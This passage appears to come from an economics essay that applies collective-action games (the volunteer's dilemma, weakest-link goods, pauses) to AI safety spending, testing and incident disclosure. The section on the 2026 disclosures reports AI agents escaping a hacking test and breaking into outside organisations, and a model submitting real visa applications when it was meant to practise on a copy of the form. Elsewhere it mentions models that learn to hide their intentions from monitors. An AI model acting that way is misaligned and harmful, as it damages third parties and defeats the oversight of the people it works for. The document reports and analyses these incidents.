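But the front-runner also loses more by delaying, because its new model probably earns more each month than a follower's and some of the model's value depends on being first. Suppose a delay by either company would lower the chance of a ruinous accident by five percentage points, and would cost the front-runner 30 and the follower 6. If the front-runner is worth 1,000, its benefit from the delay is 50 and its ratio of cost to benefit is 0.6. If the follower is worth 100, its benefit is 5 and its ratio is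 1.2, so it would not delay even if it were certain that nobody else would. If the follower is worth 400, its ratio is 0.3, which makes it the strong player. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these cases applies.

Diekmann's results for pairs give some reason to expect the front-runner to act when its advantage is large and well known. Even apart from cost, it may be the obvious volunteer if only the most capable model is dangerous, because a follower's delay would then achieve little and everyone would know whose delay counts. But a front-runner that always volunteers gives up part of its lead each time, while its rivals get the same protection without giving anything up. It could decide that it has done its share, or it could lose the lead.

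When two or three developers are nearly level, none stands out, and their situation is probably better described as a contest of endurance. Each can see what the others release and loses something while the danger lasts, but each also has a reason to wait a few more months.

A public warning event, such as a serious accident short of catastrophe, would change w for all the developers at once, even if the true risk had not changed, because w depends on the danger they perceive. If they came to think the monthly loss was twice as large, the average wait for five players would halve, from 4.8 months to 2.4. The event might also lower c, because customers would be more patient with a delayed product and rivals would be under pressure to delay too. If it showed whose model was the dangerous one, that developer might have to act at once.

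The same calculation gives a much longer wait before any warning. If developers think the danger is a tenth as large as they would after an accident, they give way a tenth as fast, and the wait grows from 4.8 months to four years.

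## How individual contributions combine

Whether one contribution is enough depends on how separate efforts combine into the shared benefit. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to protect everyone, but many safety measures need more than one contributor. For example, a developer can guard its own model perfectly and still achieve little if a thief can copy a similar model from a careless rival.

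The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that theorists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. He also described best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, for which only the smallest does. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods in much the same way, into "single best efforts", "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". Other goods need a minimum number of contributors.

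Suppose three developers spend 2, 5 and 8 on the same safety measure. The protection they get depends on the rule:

| What counts | Protection |
|---|---|
| The total | 15 |
| The largest effort | 8 |
| The smallest effort | 2 |
| At least two developers spending 5 or more | Full protection |

If the developer spending 5 spent 6 instead, everyone would be safer under the rule that counts total spending, but the extra unit would be wasted under the other three rules.

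### When the total counts

Suppose five developers each decide how much to spend on safety, and every unit one of them spends returns 0.3 units to each of the five. The group receives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units for each unit spent, but the spender gets back only 0.3 and so loses 0.7.

If each developer has 10 units and spends them all, each ends up with 15. If nobody spends anything, each keeps its 10. If four spend everything and the fifth spends nothing, the four end up with 12 each and the fifth with 22. Each developer does best by spending nothing, whatever the others do, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. The same is true whenever each unit spent returns less than 1 to the spender but more than 1 to the whole group.

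In practice, the first units contributed usually do more good than later ones. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett notes that the first cuts in pollution often cost almost nothing, so countries make some of them without any agreement. They then stop too early, as Olson's argument predicts.

The same could happen with safety spending. Suppose the first unit anyone spends returns 1.2 to each of the five developers, the second 0.9, the third 0.6, the fourth 0.3 and the fifth 0.1. Any developer would pay for the first unit if nobody else did, but none would pay for the second. The group would gain from four units, since even the fourth returns 1.5 in total. The developers are therefore in a volunteer's dilemma over the first unit and a prisoner's dilemma over the next three.

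Barrett adds that when one country does more, others may do less, because the most valuable work is already done. Some production may also move to countries with looser rules, which raises pollution there. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety could lose business to less careful rivals.

### When the largest effort counts

Barrett's example of a best-shot good is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccines. A private American foundation paid for the research, and the whole world uses the results. He argues that a country will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the full cost, as was true of the United States and polio.

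When one developer's work can benefit all the others, whether a volunteer's dilemma arises depends on how much each developer values the result. Suppose a safety technique costs 10 to develop. If it is worth 12 to one developer and less than 10 to each of the others, only the first would pay for it alone, and the rest can safely wait. If it is worth 12 to one and 11 to another, either would pay for it alone, but each would prefer that the other did. This is a volunteer's dilemma. If it is worth 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2 to five developers, none will pay for it alone, although it is worth 27 to the group. They would have to pool their money, as European states did to build the particle physics laboratory CERN.

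Several states may leave a job undone even when each would gain by doing it alone. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) gives the example of a missile system for deflecting an asteroid, and observes that leaders would rather have another capable country pay for it.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is worse for best-shot goods, and milder for weakest-link goods, than for goods where the total counts. A player that expects somebody else to make a larger effort has no reason to contribute to a best-shot good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this theory with participants who chose one after another, and reported strong support for it.

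Research fits the best-shot rule only approximately, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. A second team's work is redundant only if the first team succeeds. If each team has an independent 30% chance of finding a technique, the chance that at least one finds it is 30% with one team, 51% with two and 66% with three.

### When the smallest effort counts

On an island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Economists study such cases with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses a level of effort and bears the burden of it, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level anyone chose.

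Suppose five developers each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each developer's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. If all choose 7, each gets 14 − 7 = 7. If all choose 1, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. If four choose 7 and one chooses 1, the four each get 2 − 7 = −5 and the other gets 2 − 1 = 1.

The careless developer gains nothing from the others' care, and it would have received 7 by matching them. Any level of effort that all five developers share is an equilibrium, because a developer that did more would gain nothing from the extra effort, and one that did less would lose 2 in benefits for every 1 it saved in effort. The game is a stag hunt with more players and more levels of effort.

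The danger is that developers expect too little of each other. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a developer should choose 7 when it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 50%. It therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of one other developer, but about 84% sure of each of four others who decide independently, and about 93% sure of each of nine. Choosing 7 becomes harder to justify as the number of developers grows, even though none of them wants to free-ride.

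Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. But not every weakest-link good is a stag hunt. Barrett explains that a disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it, and that countries need only coordinate if the last country to eliminate it gains by doing so. Otherwise, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

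Barrett judges that smallpox was probably a coordination problem, because the last country to eliminate it could then stop vaccinating. Yet eradication nearly failed, because some poor countries could not afford their part and needed about $100 million from abroad over roughly ten years. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but countries gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly required. Help for the weakest country depends on the total that others give, so each can free-ride on the rest, and a weakest-link good can fail as a result.

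### When a minimum number is needed

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse a game in which everyone in a group of n players benefits if at least k of them contribute. Contributors do not get back what they put in, even if the group falls short. The game is a volunteer's dilemma when k is 1 and a stag hunt when k equals n, since everyone must then contribute for the group to benefit.

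Suppose that three of five developers must share their accident records before anyone can recognise a dangerous pattern. Each developer gains 10 if someone recognises the pattern and loses 2 if it shares its records.

| Other developers that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from not sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 | 10 |

A developer gains by sharing only if exactly two others share, because otherwise its contribution doesn't change the outcome. Three developers sharing is an equilibrium, since each would lose 8 by withdrawing. But nobody sharing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that shared alone would lose 2 and get nothing in return. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a player that expects nobody else to act should act.

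If the developers cannot agree on which three will share, each may share with some probability p. In a mixed equilibrium the chance that a developer's contribution is decisive must equal the cost divided by the benefit, or 0.2:

6p²(1 − p)² = 0.2

The 6 is the number of ways to choose two of the other four developers. The equation has two solutions for each developer's probability of sharing, 24% and 76%. At 76%, at least three developers share 91% of the time, slightly better than the 87% success rate for five players in a volunteer's dilemma with the same cost and benefit. The lower solution is unstable. If the probability fell slightly below 24%, sharing would no longer be worthwhile, and the probability would keep falling towards zero.

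A high cost also discourages sharing more here than in a volunteer's dilemma, where players act at least some of the time at any cost below the benefit. Here, a player's chance of being decisive never exceeds 37.5%, whatever the value of p, so if sharing costs more than 37.5% of the benefit, the only equilibrium in which all five behave alike is one in which nobody shares.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that the best equilibrium of this kind gets worse as the group grows, if the number of contributors needed stays the same. When the group grows to ten developers but still needs three contributors, the success rate falls from 91% to 77%.

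Some measures fail if more than a fixed number of players do not take part, however large the group. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) gives the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored its security instructions. When the cost of cooperating is low enough, there is a stable outcome in which the share of people who cooperate rises towards 100% as the group grows. But a large group reaches that outcome only if nearly everyone is cooperating at the start, and otherwise cooperation collapses.

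### Sorting AI safety measures

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2021) classifies collective action on AI by whether the actors' interests conflict and by whether success depends on one actor or several. The table sorts eight measures by the second feature. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The frontier is the capability of the most advanced model.

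| Measure | What counts | Reason | Is one volunteer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safety technique | Largest effort | Everyone can use a published discovery | Yes, if it publishes |
| Adopting the technique | Smallest effort | A developer that skips it can cause an accident that harms all | No |
| Funding research | Total | Each contribution pays for more work | Only for the most valuable projects |
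| Testing models | Smallest effort | Testing one model does not make another safe | No |
| Warning of a danger | Largest effort | One warning can inform everyone | Yes, if others believe it |
| Securing model weights | Smallest effort | A thief can choose the least protected copy | No |
| Slowing the frontier | Smallest effort | The developer that slows least sets the pace | No, if a capable rival continues |
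| Verifying a treaty | Minimum number | Inspectors need access in every state able to build the most advanced systems | No |

Finding a technique and warning of a danger are the only contributions that clearly fit the volunteer's dilemma. With most of the others, a lone volunteer may bear the full burden and still leave much of the danger in place.

Funding comes closest to the five-developer example with a return of 0.3. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international project whose members would contribute jointly to safety research, which may otherwise receive too little money because it is a public good. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could share ownership of its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Like the contributors-only rewards Olson described, these benefits would give states a reason to join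 even though they could read the safety research for free.

Slowing the frontier is a weakest-link good because the fastest developer cancels out the others' restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms share a risk of disaster that depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose developer A has a capability of 10 and developer B has 8, and each can add 1 a month. If A pauses for six months while B continues, the frontier stays at 10 for two months, until B catches up, and then rises as before. A has given up six months of progress to delay the frontier by two months, the length of its lead. If only B pauses, the frontier does not slow down.

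Players normally have a reason to match each other's contributions to a weakest-link good, but competition for customers can remove that reason and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as in the two-developer games at the start. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This may be because a developer that defects probably gains more customers from a better model than from a skipped precaution.

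The classification also depends on where the danger comes from. If each of five developers' models had its own 1% chance a month of causing a catastrophe, a pause that made one of them safe would cut the combined monthly risk from about 5% to about 4%. Each pause would then add to the total reduction in risk, and a developer that paused alone would lower the risk for as long as its pause lasted. Slowing down is a weakest-link good only if most of the risk comes from the most capable model, whoever owns it.

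### Measures that combine several kinds of effort

A safety technique may need only one developer to discover it but every developer to adopt it. Suppose discovery costs 6, adoption costs each of five developers 2, and the technique protects everyone, a benefit of 10 each, only if all five adopt it. If they all adopt it once it is published, each gains 10 − 2 = 8, except the discoverer, which gains 8 − 6 = 2. Before the discovery, the developers are therefore in a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 6.

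That assumes everyone will adopt the technique. A developer that doubts this may not look for the technique at all. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other four will all adopt it, it expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 from a discovery, which is less than the 6 it would have to spend. Looking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%, which means being about 95% sure of each of the other four if they decide independently.

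The cost of using the technique matters even more if each developer that adopts it removes a separate fifth of the danger. One developer's adoption is then worth 2 to each of the five, or 10 in total. If the technique costs 1 to use, each developer adopts it for its own protection. If it costs 3, none does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Research that reduces the cost from 3 to 1 would lead every developer to adopt the technique without any agreement between them.

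Barrett makes a related argument that a climate agreement to develop and adopt new technologies may work better than one to limit emissions, because once enough countries have adopted a technology, others may want it too. That would not help with a precaution that remained burdensome however many developers took it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that they do.

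Sometimes only one party can give a warning. During the SARS outbreak, Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, and other countries lost the chance to protect themselves. According to Barrett, the international rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may likewise be the only one that knows, so it cannot leave the warning to another volunteer. It will stay silent if it would lose more than it gained by giving the warning, even if everyone else would benefit far more than it would lose.

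The weakest security effort determines the risk from stolen model weights only among developers whose models are about equally dangerous. If only the front-runner's model could help a thief cause a catastrophe, only the front-runner's security matters. As rivals catch up, more models become worth stealing, and everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer that owns one.

Verifying a treaty involves several kinds of effort. One state could invent a device that detects large training runs, and many could share the cost of inspectors. But each state able to build the most advanced systems would have to let the inspectors in, and if one refused, the others could not tell whether it was complying.

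## Safety research, testing and warnings

One developer's safety discovery can protect its rivals' customers, and one government's test results can inform every other government. In a volunteer's dilemma, each developer or government would be tempted to leave such work to others. Yet several developers publish safety research, and Britain pays for tests that other countries can learn from. Between July and September 2026, four developers also admitted that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

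### Inventing a technique and using it

OpenAI's engineers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, one of OpenAI's most capable models reviews everything these agents write, including their reasoning. The model alerts the company to actions that may break its security rules or go against what the user wanted.

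OpenAI has described this system publicly, so other developers can copy the idea without repeating the research. Inventing such a technique can therefore be a volunteer's dilemma, but each developer that uses it must pay for the computing needed to check its own agents. Suppose the checks take a quarter as much computing as the agents' own work. A developer that skipped them would get a quarter more work out of the same chips, so it would be tempted to skip them however much OpenAI spent on its own monitor.

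Other precautions make the product itself less useful. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes them safer but slower.

Not all developers have visibly adopted published safety research yet. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan from xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai for monitoring the models they use internally, although Z.ai told the institute that it does monitor them. Developers can also fail to apply their own findings. OpenAI has published research urging developers to be careful about rewarding or punishing a model for its written reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. In May 2026 the company reported that it had accidentally rewarded or punished such reasoning, to a limited extent, in training some of its released models. It corrected the training and found no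 clear evidence of harm.

### How much safety research developers produce

The index also counts each developer's technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, excluding capabilities research and the documents that accompany new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
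| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three developers produced nine-tenths of the 127 publications. The annual total rose only from 40 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the first five months of 2026 were busier. The count treats a brief note and a major discovery equally, and it omits anything a developer keeps to itself.

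Publications can also show how much of a developer's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. In the index, Anthropic published more safety research each year up to 2025, so its share probably fell because its output on other topics, such as its products, grew faster. Titles are a crude guide to content, and blog posts are not directly comparable to papers.

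Spending would be a better measure, but developers do not generally publish separate safety budgets. Their support for outside researchers is easier to see. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth no more than about $1,000 each. The Future of Life Institute identified no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six developers.

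These are small sums beside what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, OpenAI's $7.5 million grant would buy 300. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because developers also use their chips to serve customers and do safety research, and the grant leaves out the salaries of OpenAI's own safety staff. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, intends to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, partly on making society more resilient to AI, which includes safety research and independent testing. But the money comes from a wider commitment that also covers curing diseases, so it is unclear how much will go to safety.

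### Why developers publish

Besides lowering a danger that everyone shares, safety research can benefit the developer that pays for it. This helps explain why competing companies fund so much of it and give away the results. OpenAI's monitor protects the company's own software. Researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that kept everything secret would probably find it harder to hire them. Anthropic pays outside researchers to spend four months on safety questions with its staff as mentors, which also gives it a chance to find future employees.

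Publishing can also improve a company's reputation. Developers score higher on the index for publishing, and a good grade may matter to customers, officials and staff. Regulation is another motive, since California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their new models. This explains the reports better than the research papers, which no law requires. However, Askell and colleagues note that a company may invest in safety to avoid burdensome regulation later, and that the people who run and work for companies care about more than profit.

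Safety research can have what economists call joint products, meaning that one activity yields both a private benefit and a public one. Suppose a project costs a developer 10. It makes the developer's own model more reliable, which is worth 6, and brings in recruits and goodwill worth another 5. The developer will go ahead even if every rival reads the results for free, because its private benefits total 11 before counting any reduction in the shared danger. The project therefore poses no volunteer's dilemma, and the rivals' free-riding does no harm.

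Suppose another project also costs 10 but has a private benefit of only 2, and would reduce the shared danger by an amount worth 3 to each of five developers. The group would gain 17, but the developer that pays would gain only 5, which is less than the cost, so nobody does the work. Free-riding therefore does harm by leaving useful research undone, which a count of papers cannot show. Developers acting on private motives are likely to favour research that improves products or attracts attention, and to neglect work such as checking other people's results or studying dangers that customers never notice.

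A developer may also hold back a discovery because it would help rivals sell more. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is good for both safety and business. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions that safety researchers at Google DeepMind said it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish, although this is only an impression from personal contacts.

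Three of the four developers with no safety papers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, still contribute by releasing the weights of many of their models. Outside researchers can examine these models far more closely than ones they can only use over the internet. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training. The fourth developer, xAI, had neither a grant programme nor an arrangement for giving outside researchers deep access. Of the four, it looks most like a free-rider, provided that it uses what other developers publish.

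### Sharing between developers

Some safety knowledge is too sensitive to publish. Describing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help other developers repair theirs, but it would also help an attacker. Developers exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. In March 2025, all its member companies signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and worrying new capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The subjects include advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Forum's director confirmed in testimony in June 2026 that this channel is private and separate from what the Forum publishes (Meserole, 2026).

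A private channel makes the information a club good, which members can share without using it up but outsiders cannot have. Reserving a benefit for contributors, an incentive Olson described, gives a company a reason to join. The incentive is weaker once a company has joined, because the agreement is voluntary and a member can read what the others send while contributing little. Outsiders cannot tell which members do this. Excluding other companies is also harmful when the danger is shared, because the developer that most needs to hear about a flaw affecting most models may be one that never joined.

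### Who pays for testing

Developers test their own models, but buyers and governments have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product. Britain funds a second assessment through its AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. Developers give it early access. The institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same Budget set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports.

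A single test of a model can serve every country where people use it, though it does not make other developers' models safe. The institute informs allied governments about new capabilities and dangers, gives away testing software that anyone can use, and publishes some of its findings. In August 2026 it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Ministries in countries that had paid nothing towards the institute could read that warning as easily as ministries in London could.

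Olson's formula shows why Britain might pay anyway. Suppose Britain receives 3% of the worldwide benefit, roughly its share of the world economy. Its own benefit would then exceed the cost of £66 million a year if the tests were worth more than £2.2 billion a year to the world. For a country with a tenth of Britain's share, the tests would have to be worth more than £22 billion. A small country therefore has good reason to rely on Britain's tests, and the group is "privileged" in Olson's sense if Britain values the tests enough to pay for them alone.

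Britain also keeps some of the benefits of its spending for itself. It sees models before their release, can advise developers on safety decisions, and has staff who understand the technology when ministers need them. Allied governments receive some of this knowledge, while everyone else has to wait for publication, so the countries that benefit without paying do not benefit equally.

Leaders of more than 20 countries, including Kenya, Türkiye and Bahrain, signed a statement in September 2026 asking for countries in every region to have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The statement does not settle who would pay, and a state that expects Britain or another country to supply the tests has less reason to offer to pay.

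Companies may come to bear more of the cost themselves. OpenAI's $7.5 million already helps fund research organised by the institute that tests its models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan by early 2027 to set up a safety standards body without government oversight. They could split its cost, which would make each more willing to take part, as in Weesie and Franzen's model. But a tester that depends on developers for money, or even just for access to their models, may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass them. Public funding would remove the need for developers' money, but the tester would still need access.

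### The disclosures of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, found an intruder in its systems. It contained the breach and told the police. OpenAI then discovered that its own agents had broken in after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its agents. Within weeks other developers said that their AI had also hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

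| Date in 2026 | Source of the disclosure | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder had breached its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | The intruder was OpenAI's own agents |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had hacked outside organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Its AI had done so too |
| About 19 September | Google | Its AI had done so too, which it admitted after a press report |

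Hugging Face could warn others about the attack but not explain it, because only OpenAI had the records of the test. Each later developer was likewise the best source of information about its own incident, and perhaps the only one, so none could leave that disclosure to a rival. But they could have left the general warning to OpenAI. By late July everyone knew that agents could escape from a test and attack a real company. In a volunteer's dilemma, the other players would then be expected to keep quiet.

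Instead, Anthropic and Meta came forward within 16 days of OpenAI. One explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure made it less damaging for the others to come forward. The first company to admit such an incident attracts all the attention and may look uniquely careless, while the next can point out that it happens to everyone. Amir and colleagues made a similar assumption about whistleblowers.

But silence may also have become riskier. Let D be what a developer loses by disclosing an incident itself, E what it loses if somebody else exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. A developer that considers only its own losses will disclose if:

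D < p × E

If D is 4 and E is 10, the developer discloses only when it thinks exposure is more than 40% likely. Suppose it puts that chance, p, at 30% and so keeps quiet. If a rival's disclosure cut D to 2, the threshold would fall to 20% and the developer would disclose. It would also disclose if p rose to 50%, even with D still at 4.

There were good reasons to think p had risen. Hugging Face had shown that a victim could detect an attack and publicise it without the developer's help, and journalists were also looking for such incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government testers as well as from developers.

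The risk of exposure explains Google's behaviour better than admissions becoming easier as other developers made them. Three rivals had already admitted incidents by September, so doing the same should have been easier for Google than for any of them. Google did so only after a press report, when the probability of exposure, p, was effectively 1. This argument is weaker if Google had only just learned of the incident, because then it had not been waiting.

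OpenAI's conduct towards Australia also suggests that disclosure still carried risks for developers. One of its agents breached the portal of Medicare, part of Australia's national healthcare system, and the company delayed telling the Australian government. OpenAI had made a similar admission before, but this time the victim was a state that could punish it. Australian leaders said they were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. The delay mattered because Australia needed the warning most and OpenAI was best placed to give it.

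Alternatively, the first disclosure may simply have told other developers what to search for, without changing either cost or risk. In that case it worked as a public good should, by helping rivals find their own failures. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI case developers "quickly identified similar incidents" that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Similar models had probably also reached a similar level of hacking skill at about the same time, which would explain why there were several incidents to find, but not why the admissions came so close together.

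Deciding between these explanations would require knowing when each company first learned of its own incident. If Anthropic and Meta found theirs only by searching in late July, they had not been withholding them. If they already knew, OpenAI's disclosure or the fear of exposure probably persuaded them to disclose. The timing of a later disclosure is just as ambiguous. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and others in August. Anthropic reported this to the government itself and made it public in October. The gap could mean that the company delayed disclosing the submissions or that it was slow to notice them.

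Legal duties probably played only a small part in the July disclosures. OpenAI notified the European Union, but California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The White House did not tell developers to disclose incidents immediately until October.

### Near misses

When an agent tries to break out of a test and fails, there is no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to find, so the chance of exposure is close to zero. A developer that follows the rule above will therefore disclose the attempt only if doing so has almost no downside. Yet other developers can learn as much from a near miss as from a successful attack, before anyone has been harmed.

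Several proposals are meant to make disclosure easier. In August 2026 a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, to which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the aim is to learn from failures without assigning blame. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has suggested a small voluntary scheme between countries, modelled on aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. He said the lessons of a serious incident "should not be confined to one country or one company", according to The Straits Times.

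Confidentiality lowers D, but it also limits who hears the warning. Compulsory reporting has a similar weakness. In a presentation, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically running one way, from industry to an authority. A developer could therefore meet its legal duty while its rivals kept making the same mistake, unless the authority warned them.

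## Slowing down first

A published warning keeps helping other developers after the company that issued it resumes work, but a pause by one developer stops helping once a rival catches up. The front-runner's lead, meaning the time its nearest rival needs to match its current capability, therefore limits what it can achieve by slowing down alone.

### What a lead buys

If the front-runner is L months ahead and stops for P months while its rival continues at its usual pace, the frontier stops advancing for P or L months, whichever is shorter.

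In the earlier example of a two-month lead, a one-month pause would delay every later advance by a month, and the front-runner would resume with half its lead. A longer pause would add at most one more month of delay, and after a five-month pause the front-runner would resume three months behind.

Leads between the top developers seem to be about that short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In between, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the older model on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. The older Astra scored about 57, so OpenAI had gained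 five points in two and a half months, or two points a month. If its rivals improve at the same rate, the scores imply these delays:

| Who stops | Who reaches 65 next | Points to make up | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Anthropic is already there | 0 | None |
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | 5 | 2.5 months |

These figures are rough. The rate comes from only two OpenAI models, and a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down. Developers also have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so their real leads could be longer or shorter.

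If all the American developers stopped together, their lead over China would limit how long they could pause. Amodei accepted this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects would "pull ahead" if American companies slowed down by more than their lead.

People disagree about how long that lead is. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that American developers and officials fear it is shrinking, because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are getting closer to the frontier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If that is right, the simple calculation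 understates the benefit of a pause, because it assumes that a follower can advance as fast after catching up as it did before.

In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, one act produces the whole benefit. Suppose the front-runner gains 5 from each month without new advances, because safety research has time to catch up, and loses 3 for each month it pauses. If a pause held back the frontier for as long as it lasted, the front-runner would gain 30 and lose 18 over six months, so it would volunteer. With a two-month lead, it would gain only 10 from the same pause, because rivals would catch up after two months, and it would still lose 18. The most it can gain overall is 4, by pausing for exactly two months, which uses up its lead. If the lead is worth more than 4, it does better not to pause.

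If a less careful rival takes the lead, the pause could also leave the world in more danger than if the front-runner had kept going. The front-runner can use the pause to develop and publish safety techniques, but the rival still has to adopt them.

### Three developers racing for a prize

The lead calculation leaves out how rivals respond when one developer slows down. The economist Gan (2026) included their response in a model of three developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the race. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

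A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of what the industry has at stake, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds. A developer a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

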